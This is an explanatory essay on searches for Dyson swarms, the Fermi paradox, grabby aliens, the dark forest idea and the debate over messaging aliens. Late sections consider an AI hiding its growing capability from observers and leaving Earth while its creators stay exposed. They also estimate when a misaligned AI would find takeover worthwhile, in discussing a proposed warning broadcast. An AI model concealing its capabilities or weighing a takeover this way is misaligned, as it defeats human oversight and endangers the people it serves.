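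Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for stars that give off more infrared light than expected. In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues reported on about five million stars within 1,000 light-years of Earth. They combined visible-light measurements from the Gaia satellite with data from two infrared surveys, one by NASA's WISE space telescope. Seven stars were brighter than expected at wavelengths of 12 and 22 micrometres. A Dyson swarm could explain each star's excess if it absorbed between 7 and 17 per cent of the star's light and had a temperature between 100 and 275 K.

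All seven are red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that are the most common type. Young stars often glow in the infrared because they still have discs of dust. In *Project Hephaistos*, the project's third paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) therefore checked the seven for signs of youth. A young star has weaker surface gravity than an older one of the same mass because it is larger, but these stars had normal surface gravity for mature red dwarfs.

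The team also took spectra of two of the seven, and of three similar stars whose infrared signals were too weak for the original list. Four of the five lacked the hydrogen emission that gas produces as it falls onto a young star. The fifth had a little, probably from ordinary stellar activity. Collisions between planets can also surround a star with warm dust, but astronomers have never seen enough of it around a mature red dwarf to explain these signals.

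For at least two of the stars, the extra light comes from galaxies far behind them. WISE cannot separate objects less than about six arcseconds apart at 12 micrometres, or twelve arcseconds apart at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope to observe candidates D and E, and found that a galaxy appears about one arcsecond from each star. For D, the star supplied about 80 per cent of the combined light of star and galaxy at 5.6 micrometres, but only 2 per cent at 15 micrometres.

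A swarm of the right temperature would lie within about one AU of such a dim star. It would appear less than 0.01 arcseconds wide, so Webb would have shown it as a single point of light. The spectra also contained lines that the expansion of the universe had shifted to longer wavelengths, which puts both galaxies billions of light-years away.

In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) searched existing radio, infrared and visible-light images for galaxies behind the other stars. The table combines their findings with the Webb results. H, I and J are the stars that Korn's team added.

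| Candidate | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | Radio source about 1.3 arcseconds from the star, with a spectrum typical of a black hole that is swallowing gas | Probably a galaxy; in the Webb programme |
| B | Radio source 2.6 arcseconds from the star, close to the centre of the 12-micrometre light | Very probably a galaxy |
| C | Faint object, 90 per cent likely to be a galaxy, 0.4 arcseconds from the centre of the 12-micrometre light | Very probably a galaxy |
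| D and E | Webb images and spectra | Confirmed galaxies |
| F | No other known object within five arcseconds | Unexplained; not in the Webb programme |
| G | Sharp radio images of an active black hole more than five arcseconds from the star | Confirmed galaxy |
| H | Weak infrared signal; faint object about five arcseconds away | Unclear |
| I | Weak infrared signal; no likely source found nearby | Unexplained; not in the Webb programme |
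| J | Two possible sources, neither at the centre of the infrared light | Unclear |

The fact that nobody has found a galaxy behind F or I does not make them strong candidates. Before the Webb results, Ren and colleagues rated the evidence for a background galaxy as weak for D, E, F and I, and D and E then each turned out to have one. Korn and colleagues now regard background galaxies as the leading explanation for all ten stars.

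Suazo's team had considered that background galaxies might supply the infrared light, but expected few cases. They estimated that any given star had about a 1 in 83,000 chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres, which gives two or three alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars at both wavelengths only because of a galaxy behind them. Counting all five million stars gives about 60 alignments.

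That number is too high, because many of the galaxies would also show up in visible light and the search would have rejected them. The relevant number includes only galaxies that are bright in the mid-infrared and almost invisible otherwise. Seven alignments would require about one such galaxy in every two square degrees of sky. Astronomers have counted only about one in every 30 square degrees, but those are mostly brighter than the ones needed here, and fainter galaxies are usually more numerous.

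If all ten candidates are galaxies, the search has found no swarms among five million stars, but more than one star in a million could still have one. For six of the original seven candidates, the signal at 22 micrometres was only 3.5 to 5 times the noise, even though the matching swarms would block at least 7 per cent of their stars' light. WISE would probably have missed a swarm a tenth as large. The search also treated varying brightness as a sign of youth, but gaps in a swarm could make its star's brightness vary too.

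### Searching whole galaxies

An agent that had settled a whole galaxy would be visible from much further away. In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 WISE sources that appeared larger than a point of light. According to Curtis and colleagues, Griffith's team could exclude only swarms that absorbed more than 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's starlight. Galaxies with a lot of dust, rapid star formation or an active black hole have much the same infrared colours as a galaxy full of swarms.

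In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, Brian Lacki considers the opposite extreme, a galaxy completely cloaked by a screen only just warmer than the cosmic background radiation. Such a galaxy would be dark in visible light but bright in microwaves. Lacki checked a catalogue of microwave sources from the Planck satellite and found none with the right spectrum. He could have detected a cloaked Milky Way up to about 2.3 billion light-years away. The region within that distance contains some three million galaxies and, by his estimate, 300 quadrillion rocky planets.

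From his own search and others, Lacki concluded that galaxy-wide societies are so rare that they "basically do not exist". His own search rules out only complete cloaking at very low temperatures. It confirms that an agent could not hide by cooling an entire galaxy's waste heat, because a telescope humans already built would have found it.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set limits on warmer swarms in 19,617 galaxies. They treated all the light WISE measured at 12 or 22 micrometres as possible waste heat, added a margin for error, and calculated the most power swarms could be giving off. For temperatures between 150 and 600 K, the typical limit was 500 to 900 million times the Sun's output, or 1.7 to 2.9 per cent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way.

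They then estimated how common heavily settled galaxies could be. If a fraction *f* of galaxies had large swarms, the chance of finding none in a sample of *N* would be about e^(−*fN*), which drops to 5 per cent when *f* = 3/*N*. From this they concluded that at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies turn at least 21 per cent of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at 300 K.

This conclusion is too strong. In their formula, *N* includes only galaxies whose infrared light is too faint to contain that much waste heat. A galaxy with such swarms would be too bright to be counted, so the method could not have found one. Their figure implies an *N* of about 18,600, which leaves nearly 1,000 galaxies, or 5 per cent of the sample, that might have swarms on that scale.

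Huang and colleagues had also removed galaxies with the colours of active black holes or rapid star formation. They accept that this would remove heavily settled galaxies too, but found that it made almost no difference to their estimate. Curtis and colleagues add that the percentages compare a typical limit with the starlight of one standard galaxy, though each galaxy's starlight may be quite different.

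### Testing a search with artificial swarms

Curtis's team studied only 129 nearby galaxies but modelled each in detail from its brightness at 24 wavelengths, from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. The shorter wavelengths show how many stars a galaxy has and how much dust lies in front of them, so the team could predict its natural infrared glow. Swarms would add to that glow while dimming the starlight that powers them.

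The team tested what they could detect by adding artificial swarms to the data. They made 11 versions of each galaxy, in which swarms at 300 K absorbed between 0 and 50 per cent of the starlight, and fitted all 1,419 versions with and without swarms in the model. They counted a detection only if including swarms improved the fit by a clear margin, after a penalty for the model's added complexity.

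In elliptical galaxies, which usually have little dust, the test detected half of the artificial swarms once the swarms absorbed 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. In spiral galaxies, where natural dust glows strongly, the swarms had to absorb about 20 per cent. None of the 129 real galaxies passed the test. The last column of the table gives the largest share of galaxies that could have swarms of each size, with 95 per cent confidence.

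| Starlight absorbed | Artificial swarms detected, out of 129 | Galaxies that could have such swarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | under 14.6% |
| 10% | 28 | under 10.1% |
| 25% | 112 | under 2.6% |

Even a perfect search of 129 galaxies could not have brought the last column below 2.3 per cent. Much lower values will require many more galaxies, and the team hopes to use machine learning to examine about ten million, though most of those have fewer measurements. When the team repeated its tests using only the wavelengths that the large sky surveys cover, it detected no swarms that absorbed less than 15 per cent of the starlight.

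The team also calculated the largest share of starlight that swarms could be absorbing in each real galaxy. The tightest limits, with a median below 0.3 per cent, came from 29 quiescent galaxies (those forming few new stars) that had no dominant active black hole. Each limit is the most waste heat consistent with the data. A detection requires a higher share, 4 to 5 per cent, because a model without swarms must also fit clearly worse.

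A galaxy as bright as the Milky Way gives off about 30 billion times as much light as the Sun, so an agent could completely enclose 90 million Sun-like stars in it without exceeding the 0.3 per cent limit. It could enclose more than a billion before the team had an even chance of detecting the swarms, or about six billion if the galaxy were a spiral.

An agent that preferred dim stars could take many more. Curtis and colleagues note that red dwarfs are a natural choice for a civilisation that wants a lasting supply of energy, because they are numerous and long-lived. If each emitted 3 per cent of the Sun's light, three billion of them would fit within the same limit of 90 million Suns.

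### What the searches could have missed

We can learn little from these searches about agents that use only a few stars. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method to observe the Sun's surroundings. A complete Dyson swarm around the Sun would be about ten times too faint to detect. The astronomer could confidently detect us only if we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light-years.

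Cold swarms could also go undetected, since the limits from these 129 galaxies apply only above 100 K. A swarm colder than about 25 K would give off its heat at wavelengths that none of the measurements covered. Lacki's search covers very low temperatures but only complete cloaking. All of these searches would miss swarms at 30 K that absorbed a tenth of a galaxy's starlight. A proposed space telescope called PRIMA would help by observing at wavelengths from 24 to 261 micrometres.

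Swarms could also go unnoticed in a galaxy with a dusty, active centre. In M77, one of the nearest examples, a model in which swarms absorb 18 per cent of the starlight fits about as well as one with no swarms. Leaving out the centre of the galaxy lowers the figure to 10 per cent, which suggests that much, and perhaps all, of the apparent waste heat comes from dust around the black hole. In galaxies like this, observations rule out only swarms that absorb more than 50 to 70 per cent of the starlight.

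Curtis and colleagues estimate that even settlers moving at between a thousandth and a hundredth of the speed of light would span a galaxy within about 100 million years, a short time compared with the galaxy's age. They infer that nearly every galaxy should be either untouched or fully settled. But a fully settled galaxy need not be bright, because a quiet expander could have an outpost at every star and still use far less than 0.3 per cent of their light.

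Some evidence may not have reached us yet. Half of the galaxies that Huang's team studied are more than about 270 million light-years away. If an agent in one of them began building swarms 200 million years ago, we would still see the galaxy as it was before construction. We see the most distant galaxies in Lacki's search as they were about two billion years ago.

### Why newcomers find their neighbourhood empty

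An older argument relies on the absence of aliens on Earth rather than on telescopes. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that aliens would have reached Earth by now if they existed, so their absence means we are alone. Vidal and colleagues calculate that travellers moving at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Milky Way 4,500 times since Earth formed.

They still consider the argument flawed, because nobody has searched Earth or the solar system thoroughly. Erosion and the movement of the Earth's crust would probably have destroyed any artefacts more than about four million years old. That is less than a thousandth of the planet's history, so if aliens had visited briefly at some random time, we would almost certainly find no trace. A settlement that lasted to the present should be easier to find, unless its owners kept it hidden.

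Yet even the absence of a permanent settlement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a species cannot evolve on a planet that expanders have already taken apart, or where their guards stop new civilisations from developing. Suppose expanders have filled half the universe and prevent anyone else from arising there. All new civilisations will then appear in the other half, and each will find its own planet unoccupied. They would find the same thing if there were no expanders, so they cannot tell which is true from the fact that their home planet is unoccupied. This argument does not apply to expanders that leave young life alone, as Vinding's do.

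Other galaxies provide better evidence, because expanders could have filled them without affecting Earth. But light from a fast expansion front arrives only shortly before the front itself, so finding no expanders is strong evidence against slow, bright ones but little evidence against fast ones.

### Grabby aliens

Robin Hanson and three co-authors used this reasoning to estimate how far away the nearest expanders are. Their paper, *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), calls civilisations "loud" if they expand, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent others from arising there, and "quiet" if they do none of these things. Hanson also calls loud civilisations "grabby".

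The model assumes that intelligent life requires *n* "hard steps" to evolve, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet remains habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing intelligent life. Red dwarfs can shine for trillions of years, so most intelligent life should appear around them in the distant future. Hanson and his co-authors calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should appear later than today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

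Humanity therefore seems to have arrived surprisingly early. Their explanation is that loud civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from evolving, so any civilisation like ours has to appear before then.

The model has three parameters. The history of life on Earth gives a rough value for *n*. The paper estimates how often loud civilisations appear by assuming that humanity's date of appearance is typical of theirs. Because we cannot see any, it infers that they expand quickly. With these values, the model implies that loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we may meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

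If loud civilisations start out quiet, these results also limit the number of quiet ones. Suppose that one quiet civilisation in 1,000 becomes loud. There are so many galaxies for each loud civilisation that, even with 1,000 quiet ones for every loud one, we should not expect another quiet civilisation in the Milky Way. The paper estimates that the Milky Way would have had another only if no more than about one quiet civilisation in 10,000 could ever become loud.

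This makes a crowded dark forest less likely but does not rule it out. Hunters that destroyed nearly everyone who tried to expand could keep the proportion below one in 10,000. They would have to be extremely reliable, because a single civilisation that escaped them could take a million galaxies.

The model depends heavily on humanity being early, which is uncertain. Vidal and colleagues cite a finding that the Sun formed after about 86 per cent of the stars the Milky Way has produced so far. Humanity looks early mainly compared with civilisations that might arise in the far future, many of them around red dwarfs, where nobody knows whether advanced life can evolve. There may also have been no hard steps. Daniel Mills and colleagues argued in 2025 that complex life and humans may have appeared roughly when changes in the Earth's environment, such as rising oxygen, made them possible.

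Another weakness is that the model uses the silence to set the expansion speed, so the silence cannot count as a successful prediction. The model also treats humanity's date as typical of civilisations that become loud, although humanity has not become loud and may never do so. Hanson and his co-authors acknowledge that the changes loud civilisations make may be too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case, expansion could be slower, and careful searches might find the edges of their territories as long circular arcs across the sky.

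### Does silence favour hiding?

The dark forest hypothesis predicts silence, but observing silence supports it only over rival hypotheses that make silence less likely. The silence does not favor it over the hypothesis that the universe is empty, because an empty universe would be at least as quiet as one full of hiders.

Suppose an AI starts by giving equal probability to four possibilities. If nobody is there, silence is certain. If expanders exist but are fast and far away, silence is likely, say 90 per cent. If they are nearby and easy to see, silence is very unlikely, say 1 per cent. If everybody hides, suppose 100 civilisations are within range of our telescopes and each has a 99 per cent chance of never doing anything we would have noticed. The chance that we notice none of them is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

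To update, the AI multiplies each starting probability by the chance of silence and divides by the total.

| Explanation | Before | Chance of silence | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there | 25% | 100% | 44% |
| Everybody hides | 25% | 37% | 16% |
| Expanders are far away | 25% | 90% | 39% |
| Expanders are nearby and visible | 25% | 1% | 0.4% |

The silence nearly rules out visible expanders nearby, but it also makes it less likely that everyone is hiding. If hiding were perfect, the probability of universal hiding and the probability that nobody is there would each rise from 25 to 34 per cent. Silence therefore cannot make hiding more likely relative to an empty universe, however well everyone hides.

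The starting probabilities are invented, and an AI with good independent reasons to expect many civilisations would give an empty universe a much lower one. If it started with 5 per cent for an empty universe and 45 per cent for hiding, with the other two unchanged, hiding would end at about 38 per cent. Most of the case for a dark forest therefore has to come from evidence about how often life arises and how civilisations behave.

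Even if every civilisation hides, hiding may not be necessary. Civilisations might stay quiet by agreement, for the sake of younger species, or because each wrongly believes that the others are dangerous. If a quarter of the universes in which everybody hides contain effective hunters, the AI's 16 per cent probability that everybody hides implies a 4 per cent chance of hunters. That risk is low enough for many agents with much to gain from expanding, but far too high for an AI that wants only 32 paperclips.

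If hunters regularly let their targets build thousands of swarms before attacking, some of the ruins might still be absorbing starlight and glowing in the infrared. The absence of such ruins suggests that hunters, if they exist, strike early or clean up afterwards. It should therefore give little reassurance to an AI that plans to grow quickly through its vulnerable stage.

Better telescopes could change these estimates, but mostly if they found something. If a new survey had a 20 per cent chance of exposing somebody in a universe full of hiders, finding nothing would lower the odds of such a universe, relative to an empty one, by a fifth. Finding a single outpost that had tried to disguise its heat would raise those odds greatly.

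## Is it too late to hide? The debate over messaging aliens

The debate over messaging aliens is the only one in which people have argued about concealment as a policy they could adopt now. Anyone with access to a powerful enough radio dish can send a message to other stars, whereas nobody has to decide this decade whether to settle the Galaxy.

Few people have tried to message aliens. *Speaking Out to Outer Space* counts 14 relevant messages between 1962 and 2018. The early senders were political and scientific elites who celebrated nation, science and high culture. Companies and private individuals joined in later, which makes it harder to agree on who may send what.

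In October 2017 a team of scientists and artists beamed music and mathematics lessons to Luyten's Star, a red dwarf 12.36 light-years away, according to Scientific American's *Interstellar Message Beamed to Nearby Exoplanet*. The signal should arrive in early 2030, so the earliest possible reply would reach Earth in 2042. The message had only a hundredth of the effective power of the Arecibo radar, according to Centauri Dreams' *Whispering At The Stars* (2017). Radio telescopes like ours might detect its energy but could not read it. In February 2026 a project marking Voyager's fiftieth anniversary was inviting Australians to contribute to another message into deep space, according to *Last chance for Australians to send message to the universe* (2026).

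### Why the critics want to wait

Brin (2013), a critic of messaging, rejects the claim that he and his allies are acting out of fear of the unknown. In *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* he asks for conversation, patience and due diligence. He also signed a 2015 statement, quoted by The Space Review, which said that nobody can predict whether aliens will be benign or hostile and called for a worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion before anyone sends a message. John Billingham and James Benford had already proposed a moratorium until there was an international consensus, in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011).

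Part of their case is that the senders of a message would expose everyone on Earth to whatever followed without getting their consent. Vidal and colleagues add that the senders could not take responsibility for consequences that might arrive hundreds or thousands of years later. In *Reviewing METI*, John Gertz compares this with medicine, where researchers need an ethics board's approval before they experiment on anyone. He calls METI "unwise, unscientific, potentially catastrophic, and unethical", as quoted in *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017).

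Waiting also has little downside, and it keeps the choice open, since nobody can recall a message after sending it. A reply from 100 light-years away would take 200 years, so 20 years of debate beforehand would lengthen the wait by only a tenth. Listening might meanwhile reveal something about who is out there, and Billingham and Benford say that searches have covered very little so far. This argument works even if most aliens are friendly, because it requires only a small chance of disaster and some prospect of learning more.

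### Why others want to transmit

The Russian radio engineer Alexander Zaitsev, who helped send several interstellar messages, argued in *The SETI Paradox* that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is pointless if every civilisation listens but is too cautious to transmit. Some civilisation has to transmit first, and one that refuses has little right to expect others to do it.

Douglas Vakoch, the founder of METI International, argues that we should transmit first because aliens may already be watching us and waiting for a deliberate attempt at contact before they respond. If so, years of listening would find nothing, however good our telescopes became, and the critics' policy of waiting to learn more would fail.

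In *Rationale for METI*, Zaitsev (2011) also denied that silence protects anyone. He argued that advanced aliens would have noticed the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere long ago and kept watching. They would then discover our technology from the radars that astronomers use to study asteroids and planets. He estimated that they were about a million times as likely to detect these radars as our messages. Astronomers also need radar to track dangerous asteroids quickly, so he thought a ban that covered it would increase the real danger from asteroids to avoid an imaginary threat.

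This makes messages look useless as well as harmless. If aliens had a one in 1,000 chance of finding us through radar, messages would raise that chance by only one in a billion. Vakoch's argument avoids this problem but works only if aliens are already watching, because his messages are meant to show them that we want to talk, not where we live.

Zaitsev's last argument was that a civilisation forbidden to send messages to others would lose interest in existence and die of apathy. He offered no evidence for this, and humanity has sent so few messages that its will to live seems unlikely to depend on them.

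Messaging aliens could bring large benefits. Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, argues that cooperative civilisations would outlast hostile ones because they could defend one another, and that they could teach us how young civilisations tend to destroy themselves. He thinks there is almost certainly a cooperative civilisation within 100 light-years, but this depends on his assumption that such civilisations spread until they occupy at least 1 per cent of habitable planets, which nobody has observed.

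*Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) concludes that the question is undecidable. It treats the value of sending a message as

*p*<sub>d</sub>⟨*M*⟩ − *C*,

where *p*<sub>d</sub> is the chance that somebody detects it, ⟨*M*⟩ the average value of what follows and *C* the financial cost. Nobody knows whether ⟨*M*⟩ is positive or negative. A more powerful transmitter raises *p*<sub>d</sub>, which makes a good decision better and a bad one worse, but gives no help in telling them apart.

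### What the rules cover

The International Academy of Astronautics, a non-governmental body, has maintained voluntary principles for SETI researchers since 1989. In 1995 its SETI committee drafted a second set, on sending messages. The academy took its proposals to the United Nations in 2000, and the UN "noted the report and filed it", according to a letter from Brin, Gertz and other critics in Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017).

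The International Academy of Astronautics has updated its principles for the first time since 2010, in the *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June. The rule on replying to aliens was among the most disputed parts. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) reports that an October 2024 draft made the rule stricter than the 2010 version, and that an August 2025 draft offered softer alternatives. Under the final text, researchers who have confirmed a detection should send no reply until international consultations have taken place through the UN and similar bodies. The declaration leaves the procedure for those consultations to a separate agreement.

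According to a footnote, the declaration does not cover METI before a detection. Under the declaration, researchers should therefore not reply to a civilisation they have detected, but they may message undetected ones. The International Academy of Astronautics (2026) says in its press release that the decision to reply belongs to all of humanity. The same seems to be true of the decision to send the first message.

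Vidal and colleagues confirm that no policy currently guides or limits METI. Gertz (2016), in *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI*, wants governments to regulate it through agency rules, national laws and treaties. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), which defends METI, also calls for guidelines but argues that they must be reasonable enough for senders to follow willingly, because nobody can prevent unauthorised transmissions.

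### How far away Earth is detectable

*Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far away humanity could detect a copy of itself, using only technology that exists or is already in development.

| Sign of technology | Greatest distance | Observation assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary radar at Arecibo | 12,000 light-years | 1 hour with an array of 197 radio dishes |
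| NASA's Deep Space Network, which sends commands to spacecraft | 65 light-years | the same |
| Nitrogen dioxide, mainly from vehicles and power stations | 5.7 light-years | 300 hours with a six-metre space telescope |
| Leakage from mobile phone networks | 4 light-years | 1 hour with the radio array |
| City lights | 0.036 light-years | 300 hours with the space telescope |

The nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, just too far for our phone networks to be detected from there. The nitrogen dioxide in our atmosphere would be detectable only from the Alpha Centauri system, and that estimate uses the 1980 peak, when there was two to three times as much of the gas as there is now.

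Sheikh and colleagues' estimate of the Deep Space Network's range looks much too short, because it gives the network's strongest transmitter about 20,000 times less effective power than Arecibo. The network's largest dishes are 70 metres wide, against Arecibo's 305, so they have about a nineteenth of the area and concentrate a beam about a nineteenth as strongly. The transmitter's 400 kilowatts is 40 per cent of Arecibo's roughly one megawatt. Its effective power should therefore be only about 50 times less than Arecibo's, which gives a range of around 1,700 light-years.

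For now the correction makes little difference, because none of these signals has had time to travel that far. Arecibo opened in 1963, so its earliest transmissions are 63 light-years away. They won't reach the limit of its range until about the year 14,000. The telescope collapsed in 2020 (Williams, 2026, *A Brief-ish History of METI. Part II*), but the signals it had already sent are still travelling.

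The radar is also easy to miss. Its high effective power comes from concentrating the signal on about one twenty-millionth of the sky, and an observer has to be inside the beam and listening at the right frequency to detect it. The Deep Space Network's beams are more predictable because they follow spacecraft. When an antenna on Earth sends commands to a Mars orbiter, most of the signal misses the orbiter and continues into space. Space Daily's *Humanity never chose to announce Earth to the galaxy* (2026) reports that a study of the network's logs from 2005 to 2024 found that a distant observer in line with Earth and Mars would have been in one of these beams 77 per cent of the time.

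More sensitive receivers would extend all these ranges. An array 10,000 times as sensitive could detect the phone networks from 400 light-years away, although the signals would take 400 years to get there.

Zaitsev says Earth's oxygen, a sign of life, has been visible for more than 200 million years. Light needs at most about 100,000 years to reach anywhere in the Milky Way, so every civilisation in the Galaxy with good enough telescopes could already know that Earth has life, and it is far too late to hide it.

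### Life, radio and growth reveal different things

A critic of METI can accept all this and still object to sending messages. Oxygen shows that a planet probably has life, and radio shows that something there builds machines. A rapidly growing AI would show that the planet was becoming powerful, which is what neighbours should fear according to the dark forest argument.

Earth's long survival is some evidence that nobody nearby destroys planets merely for having life, though this evidence is weakened because we would not be here if somebody had destroyed Earth. It is much poorer evidence about how aliens react to technology. Strong radio signals have been leaving Earth for only about a century, so even an attack sent in response at almost the speed of light could have reached us by now only from within about 50 light-years. No aliens have yet had a chance to react to an AI expanding from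 Earth.

*Reworking the SETI Paradox* argues that METI adds no special risk because Earth already displays signs of its life and technology. It also notes that METI is the only one of these signs we fully control, which critics can use to argue that it is the obvious one to withhold.

### An AI whose neighbours may know its address

An AI that starts on Earth could not hide the planet's life or call back a century of radio signals, but it could still hide how capable it had become.

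Most possible observers can't have detected Earth's technology yet. By Ivliev's figure of about 10,000 stars within 100 light-years, our early broadcasts have reached roughly one in ten million of the Milky Way's stars. The AI would have centuries before observers in most of the Galaxy could notice anything unusual, but perhaps only a few years before observers at the nearest stars could.

An advanced AI would have to decide what to do about Earth's existing radio signals without knowing whether any alien neighbours had already noticed them. Switching the signals off would give neighbours who had not yet noticed Earth less time to do so. But a neighbour that had noticed would see the signals stop and might wonder whether Earth's inhabitants had died or were hiding. Keeping the signals at their usual level would look less suspicious to that neighbour, but would give the others longer to find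 Earth.

To hide its growth, an AI would have to keep its energy use low or keep its heat output within what moons and planets already give off. That might not fool an experienced neighbouring civilisation, which could expect powerful AI to follow soon after radio. On Earth the gap was about 130 years. If a civilisation 60 light-years away detected Arecibo's first radar signals in 2023 and immediately launched an attack at nearly the speed of light, the attack would arrive in about 2083, whether or not the AI had done anything conspicuous.

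Moving away would protect the AI from such an attack. A small machine that left at a tenth of the speed of light could be five light-years from Earth in 50 years, and its enemies would still know only its old location. The people who built it would remain exposed and might build another AI. Moving would fail if alien probes were already in the solar system and saw it leave.

### Warning aliens about AI

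One proposal, posted in late 2025 on a forum for effective altruists, is to use METI against a dangerous AI. Its premise is that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, could spread faster by radio than by spacecraft. The AI would send other civilisations a program or building instructions, and anyone who ran the program or followed the instructions would create a copy of the AI.

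Humans would send a warning first, while they still controlled the transmitters. It would tell aliens not to run or build anything based on a message from Earth until they had somehow verified that no malicious AI was in charge. It would also ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its creators well.

The message is partly meant for the AI, whose training data would include the warning. If the AI expected aliens to ignore its signals, it would gain less from taking over Earth and should accept less risk to do so. If it thought aliens might reward kindness to its creators, it would have a reason to keep humans alive and give them decent lives.

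The proposal is to use the Deep Space Network or a radio telescope like Arecibo during idle periods to repeat a short digital message in several formats. One suggested target is the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away. A signal and its reply would take about five million years, so the AI could not quickly establish that nobody was listening.

Several commenters thought messaging aliens was hopeless. One objected that aliens would be too far away, in unknown directions, and that reaching them would take enormous energy. A defender replied that a beam aimed at Andromeda would cover many stars at once, and that aliens might have receivers as large as a Dyson swarm.

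A defender in Andromeda could receive a warning from Earth more easily than one might expect. An Arecibo beam would be more than 1,000 light-years wide by the time it arrived. Sheikh and colleagues' formula implies that detecting a steady tone there would take an array with about 1,400 square kilometres of dishes, a little less than the area of Greater London. Reading a message at ten bits a second would take about 8.5 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Brazil. Even the larger array would be tiny for a civilisation with a Dyson swarm, but such a civilisation probably needs the warning least. Another commenter made a similar point, suggesting that aliens would have gone through their own AI transition thousands or millions of years ago.

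The defender's main reply was that the message only has to make the AI less confident, even if it never arrives. He compared sending it to shouting through an open window that a man named Jack is about to kill you. You don't know whether police are outside, but you hope to affect what Jack does.

A small doubt would rarely prevent a takeover. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding and gets nothing if it fails, while cooperating would give it half of what success would bring. The warning would have to reduce the value it places on success by more than 44 per cent to change its decision. Since the AI could still expand by spacecraft, only an AI that was almost undecided would probably change its mind.

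Persuading an AI to spare humanity afterwards might be easier. Earth receives less than a two-billionth of the Sun's output, so an AI could leave us that sunlight even for a one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth a thousandth of the Sun's output. But an AI could think of this without anyone sending a message. One commenter concluded that the broadcast would make no difference. If the idea could influence an AI through its training data, publishing it would be enough.

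The proposal acknowledges that the warning might make aliens distrust Earth even if humanity built a safe AI, and that promoting it could make the AI safety movement look strange. It treats giving away our position as a smaller concern, because any aliens able to harm us have probably already seen signs of life on Earth, such as oxygen. But the warning would also tell them that Earth may soon produce a machine dangerous to everyone within reach, which those signs could not reveal. Aliens in Andromeda could do nothing about it for millions of years, but the beam would first pass stars in our own galaxy, where frightened aliens could act much sooner.

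## Does being seen lead to attack?

A neighbour that notices an agent might ignore it, study it or have no way of reaching it. The benefits of hiding outweigh its drawbacks only if enough of the neighbours that could notice the agent would attack it.

Even neighbours that wished each other no harm might attack out of fear. Universe Today's *First Contact Could Turn Out Well for Humanity* explains this with a person lost in the woods who meets a stranger. They would do best to find the way out together, but the stranger might be a robber, so knocking him out first seems safest. The stranger can reason the same way, and each can guess what the other is thinking, which gives both another reason to hit first. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Others call it a Hobbesian trap, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

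Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) argue in *A Game of Stars* that first contact could create this trap. They start from the view that words get their meaning from how people use them. A linguist can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers and watching what they do, but civilisations that only exchange signals cannot, so they would never really understand each other. According to Dam, they then apply a two-player model of the Cold War in which war is the safer choice for a player who cannot tell what the other will do. They do not advise a first strike, which they say "might be premature", but they conclude that spreading a neighbour's location would be dangerous.

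Translation may matter less than this suggests, because a hostile agent would send friendly messages too. In a 2023 reply described by Universe Today, the philosopher Steven Firth argues that the trap arises only because both sides put avoiding losses first. He thinks a species with advanced technology must have learned to cooperate, so each side has reason for hope. But members of a species can cooperate with each other, as soldiers in an army do, and still treat outsiders badly. Whether fear leads to war depends more on how likely a first strike is to succeed.

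### When striking beats waiting

In *Dark Forest Theory*, Ou calculates how likely an attack must be before an agent should strike. In the model, two agents have located each other. Let *q* be the chance that a strike destroys its target, *r* the chance that the other agent will strike, *M* the loss from extinction and *K* the cost of launching a strike.

An agent that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds, so its expected loss is *rqM*. An agent that strikes first pays *K*. If its strike fails, which has a chance of 1 − *q*, the target strikes back and succeeds with chance *q*. The expected loss from striking is therefore (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*. Setting the two losses side by side and dividing by *qM* shows that striking is better when

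*r* > 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

Suppose strikes succeed 80 per cent of the time and an agent loses 1 per cent of *M* by launching one. The threshold is 0.2 + 0.0125, or about 21 per cent. An agent that sees a 30 per cent chance of being attacked expects to lose 0.24*M* by waiting and 0.17*M* by striking, so it should strike. If it sees a 10 per cent chance, it expects to lose only 0.08*M* by waiting, so it should wait.

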